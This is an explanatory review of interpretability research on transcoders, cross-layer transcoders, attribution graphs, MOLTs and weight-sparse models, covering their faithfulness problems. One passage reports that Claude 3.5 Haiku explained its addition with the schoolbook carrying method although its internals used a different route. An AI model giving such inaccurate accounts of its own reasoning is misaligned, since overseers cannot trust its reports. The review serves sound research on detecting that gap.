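To test whether this was planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, then had the model finish each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was about equally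 likely to produce the new rhyme with either line. The altered line had therefore not set up the new rhyme, and there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

This differs from the result for Haiku, where the planned word shaped the whole line. Model size is one possible reason, but the experiments also differed. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a particular word, while Hanna and Ameisen activated features for sounds. A writer can lead up to "rabbit" much more easily than to an unspecified word that rhymes with "grab it".

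They also ran a test closer to the one on Haiku. They found a few features in the couplet circuits that promoted a specific word before the model wrote it, and activated them while the models continued children's stories. This often made the models write the word. The larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night", but few outputs contained the word while also staying coherent and adapting the context to it. The features were also rare in the couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers activated them. Even on this test, Qwen-3 seems to plan at most a few words ahead.

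### Whether Anthropic still uses cross-layer transcoders

It is unclear whether Anthropic's team still relies on CLTs in 2026. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that better methods would probably replace CLTs, and that per-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons could produce useful graphs in the meantime.

In the later work described so far, Anthropic researchers used several tools. In July 2025, the team used SAEs instead of transcoders to trace attention. Ameisen's study with Hanna used per-layer transcoders, the only kind circuit-tracer listed for Qwen-3. Both choices had practical reasons, so neither shows that the team had given up on CLTs for Claude.

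Researchers elsewhere also have more options. In 2026 Neuronpedia's menu listed two newer tools, the Jacobian Lens and Natural Language Autoencoders, alongside its circuit tracer. Hanna and Ameisen mention recent evidence that circuit tracing may work with neurons alone, which would remove the need to train a replacement. These alternatives aren't direct evidence of what Anthropic uses internally, but they make it risky to assume that the team still relies mainly on its methods from March 2025.

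### Which findings needed scale or access

Hanna and Ameisen report that the circuits for two-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B, as in the Dallas example, look similar to those in Claude, which they describe as vastly larger. Anthropic's fellows found the Gemma circuits with an open model and the transcoders from *Gemma Scope*, so they didn't need access to Claude or a cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic discovered the circuit in Haiku first, but a small group with the right software could have found it in Gemma.

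The findings about languages depend partly on model size. The fellows who built circuit-tracer also studied multilingual representations in small open models, so these are not unique to large models. But Lindsey and colleagues compared translations of the same paragraphs and found that Haiku used the same features across languages more often than the smaller 18L did. The difference was especially large for pairs of languages that do not share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese.

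Planning a whole line of verse seems to need a more capable model than the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied. They also say that models of this size struggle with some of the other complex tasks in the Haiku study, including those where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer. A better transcoder can't reveal a mechanism the model lacks. It is harder to tell how much the 30 million features mattered, because Lindsey and colleagues did not report whether a smaller CLT would have found the "rabbit" features. An even larger one might have found planned words in more of the poems.

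Access to a commercial model mattered most for questions about that model. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the attribution graph showed one path estimating the sum and another working out that it ended in 5. When researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Only someone with access to Haiku's internals could discover that this explanation was wrong. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, though they could run a similar test on any open model that can add and answer questions.

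## Whether a transcoder computes what the original layer computes

Both groups trained their transcoders to match the outputs of MLP layers, but a network can match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. A transcoder could therefore mislead researchers about how the layer works, much as Haiku got its sum right but described a method it hadn't used.

The fellows' tests could not rule out that a transcoder computes something different from the original layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders are at least on par with SAEs in "faithfulness", but it measures this by how little the model's predictions suffer when a transcoder replaces a layer. The results also do not show whether transcoders share the known failures of SAEs, such as reconstruction errors that disturb a model more than random errors of the same size.

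### Memorising a common input

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that transcoders can fail in a way that SAEs cannot. An SAE only describes what a vector contains, so it is valid if the description is readable and accurate. A transcoder is also meant to show how the layer produced the vector, and it can be wrong about that. Olah, who co-wrote Anthropic's January 2024 note, admits that when switching from SAEs to transcoders, "we underappreciated what a radical change this was".

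In his toy model, the original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons for each number do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder learns almost exactly the same neurons. Olah then replaces 5% of the examples with a single repeated input, p, which has a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The original layer does not treat p as special, but the transcoder learns an extra feature for it:

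contribution to y = p × ReLU(k · (p · x) − b)

Here k and b are constants, and p · x is the sum of the first three numbers. If k is 1 and b is 2, the input p gives a sum of 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and produces the correct output, (1, 1, 1). The features for the three separate numbers rotate so that they stay off when the input is p.

The sparsity penalty favours this solution because treating the three numbers separately takes three active features, while memorising p takes one. Olah used a tanh penalty, as Anthropic did for its CLTs. This penalty roughly counts active features, so memorising p lowers it by about two features' worth each time p appears. If the penalty is activation times decoder length, memorising reduces it less, from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the strength of the penalty multiplied by how often p appeared.

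Both solutions have zero error on p, so reconstruction error cannot tell them apart. They differ on nearby inputs. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), assuming the other features stay off. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, shows this difference directly:

| | Original layer: inputs 1, 2, 3 | Memorising feature: inputs 1, 2, 3 |
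|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two tables, treated as lists of nine numbers, have a cosine similarity of 0.58. A researcher who traced the second output through the transcoder would wrongly conclude that that output depended on all three inputs.

Olah calls the work very preliminary, and the toy model cannot show how often transcoders compute something different from the original layer in practice. Language models probably do memorise some common passages, and a memorising feature would then be accurate. Per-layer transcoders are also limited in how much their computation can differ from the original, because each has to produce the right output after only one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them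 the same program.

### Skipping a step with a cross-layer feature

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken that safeguard, because an early feature can supply part of a later layer's output directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains none of this mutual reinforcement, so it misdescribes the mechanism if the reinforcement does occur in 18L.

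In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), researchers tested the problem on a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

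h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines their results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| Inputs a, b, c, d | First layer e, f, g, h | Second layer i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

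The two mechanisms respond differently to a change made between the layers. In the first row of the table, setting e to zero after the first layer changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0. The CLT's answer would still be 1, because its features had already written it without using e.

The penalty that encourages CLTs to merge chains of similar features also favors this shortcut, because giving an active feature a second decoder vector adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in the next layer.

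But sixteen inputs are very few, and lookup tables soon become impractical as that number grows. A network that checked ten XORs in the same way would need 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true combination would need 1,024 features. In a language model, a CLT might still use shortcuts for common phrases, where a small table covers many training examples.

The evidence from language models is less conclusive because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in otherwise the same way did not. This fits the theory that CLTs skip later steps, but it could also happen if the CLT correctly merged many copies of early features.

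Per-layer transcoders and the CLT also disagreed about how Gemma 2 2B produces "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a common software licence it had memorised. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs helped produce "sell". The CLT graph had no such features and relied mainly on direct connections from the first two layers, as if the model had only memorised the text. The verb features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing similar lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The model therefore seems to have a general mechanism that the CLT missed, although the per-layer graph may exaggerate its role in the memorised passage.

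One proposed fix is to add the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that two vectors of length 1 count as 2 instead of the √2 they give when concatenated into one vector. In an informal trial on Qwen-3, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. This may be partly because tanh is nearly flat for strongly active features, whichever way the lengths are combined. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, but the researchers had not tested it.

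### Interventions and error terms

Researchers can test a graph by changing features in the original model, as Anthropic did with the Texas and California features in Haiku, but the experiment must target the step in dispute. In the XOR network, changing the input a would alter the answer whether the network calculated it in two steps or looked it up. Only changing an intermediate value, such as e, could distinguish the two methods.

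Ameisen and colleagues also point out a weakness in interventions that hold attention patterns fixed. These almost always confirm a direct connection between two features, because the graph and the experiment use the same decoder and encoder vectors. If the graph has feature A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C also weakens. The case studies usually changed several features at once, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, and checked only the general direction of the result.

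In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, the team removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another test, the team made the same change to 18L and to its local replacement model and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

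Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the test gave no sign that CLTs were much less faithful overall. But a few skipped steps could easily go unnoticed in an average over many changes.

Error terms show how much of the original layer's output a transcoder fails to reproduce. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a researcher could see that the graph did not explain the refusal. But the memorising feature in Olah's toy model has zero error on p because its output there is exactly right, so a small error term doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

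### How trained transcoders respond to small changes

Comparing Jacobians can reveal some differences that reconstruction error misses. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a per-layer transcoder with that of the original layer in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Most of the agreement came from features that closely matched individual neurons. These features alone reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05.

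The low total is not surprising, because each active feature contributes one simple pattern to the transcoder's Jacobian, and a few dozen patterns can't capture the combined effect of thousands of neurons. In late layers, a small set of the most active neurons did about as well as the full transcoder, or better. Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, activating it produces one large component in the Jacobian and perhaps nine small ones, and the small ones are side effects of superposition that aren't worth modelling.

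The gap between the two groups of features is more worrying because features that combine neurons in new ways are the main reason to train a transcoder, yet they accounted for almost none of the similarity. They also matched the layer less well when Shabalin and Piotrowski examined features one at a time, so the number of active features doesn't fully explain the gap.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, because a feature that reflects something in the original layer should normally appear both times.

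| Features in the transcoder | Features that reappeared | Of these, matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Increasing the number of features in a transcoder about 30-fold only about doubled the number that reappeared. Still, roughly 11,500 of the reappearing features in the largest transcoder did not match any individual neuron, so the stable features were not all copies of neurons. One case study found transcoder features for the colour red that combined two to four neurons and had a clearer meaning than any of those neurons alone.

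Shabalin and Piotrowski are still unsure how many of the new features the original model uses. Their Jacobian test covers only very small changes, so a feature that does poorly on it might still predict the effect of a larger intervention.

They also looked briefly at two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is weak, because a feature that the model really computes across several layers would not closely resemble a single neuron either.

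### Training a closer replacement

Olah proposes adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

additional loss = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating the full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, so the training program instead compares how the two networks respond to a small change in a random direction. In the absolute-value example, a change in the direction (1, −1, 0) changes the original layer's output by the same amounts. But it doesn't affect the memorising feature, because the sum of the three numbers stays the same, so the extra loss penalises this feature.

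This removed the memorising feature from Olah's toy model, although some of the remaining features were still slightly rotated. He also found that transcoders could largely avoid the sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian while being barely active. Olah reports no test of the extra loss on a language model.

A simpler change is to initialize the encoder vectors to point in the directions of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that with this change, 92% of features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B at least moderately resembled a neuron, up from 11%, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. But the change makes the transcoder more like the neurons it was supposed to improve on, and features that resemble neurons may still not work together as the neurons do.

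Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, change the architecture instead. A mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, replaces an MLP layer with

MOLT(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × (U_t · V_t · x)

Each transform t has a gate φ, which is zero on most inputs. When the gate is nonzero, the matrices U_t and V_t transform the incoming vector, whereas a transcoder feature can only add more or less of one fixed direction. In the absolute-value example, one transform could copy the first three numbers whenever all three were positive. With its gate held at 1, this single active unit would map (0.9, 1, 1) to itself and have the correct Jacobian.

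Lindsey and colleagues wanted to avoid lookup-table features like those they had found for addition. A model may instead represent numbers geometrically and add them with a simple transformation. A transcoder would break that transformation into many special cases.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the compute. On 18L, MOLTs also had Jacobians substantially closer to the original layer's at the same L0. This similarity declined as transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs. These comparisons somewhat favour MOLTs, because one active transform can do far more than one active transcoder feature. The largest transforms had rank 512, so each could carry 512 independent directions. Lindsey and colleagues matched the two methods for total parameters, but that does not make an active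 transform as simple as an active feature.

MOLTs are also harder to interpret. To build a graph, a researcher needs SAE features from before and after the layer and must label each connection with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but others responded to common words such as "is" without a clear purpose. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and do not claim that MOLTs are strictly better than transcoders.

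### Models with sparse weights

Researchers would not need a replacement if the original model were readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest model, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. The models performed much worse when the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest, so the circuits were necessary for these tasks as well as sufficient.

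One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, as did similarly capable models with ordinary weights. Correctly predicting a failure on unusual inputs is stronger evidence for a mechanism than reproducing correct answers on familiar inputs.

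*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and tried to explain single weights. It found evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, but found no such evidence in the ordinary models it tested.

So far, the method works only on small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues manually interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More complex tasks still involved polysemantic parts. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

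To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on the colon after "while True", had a weaker effect. These are only two examples. The bridged sparse model is also itself a replacement, so it could match the ordinary model's activations while computing them differently.
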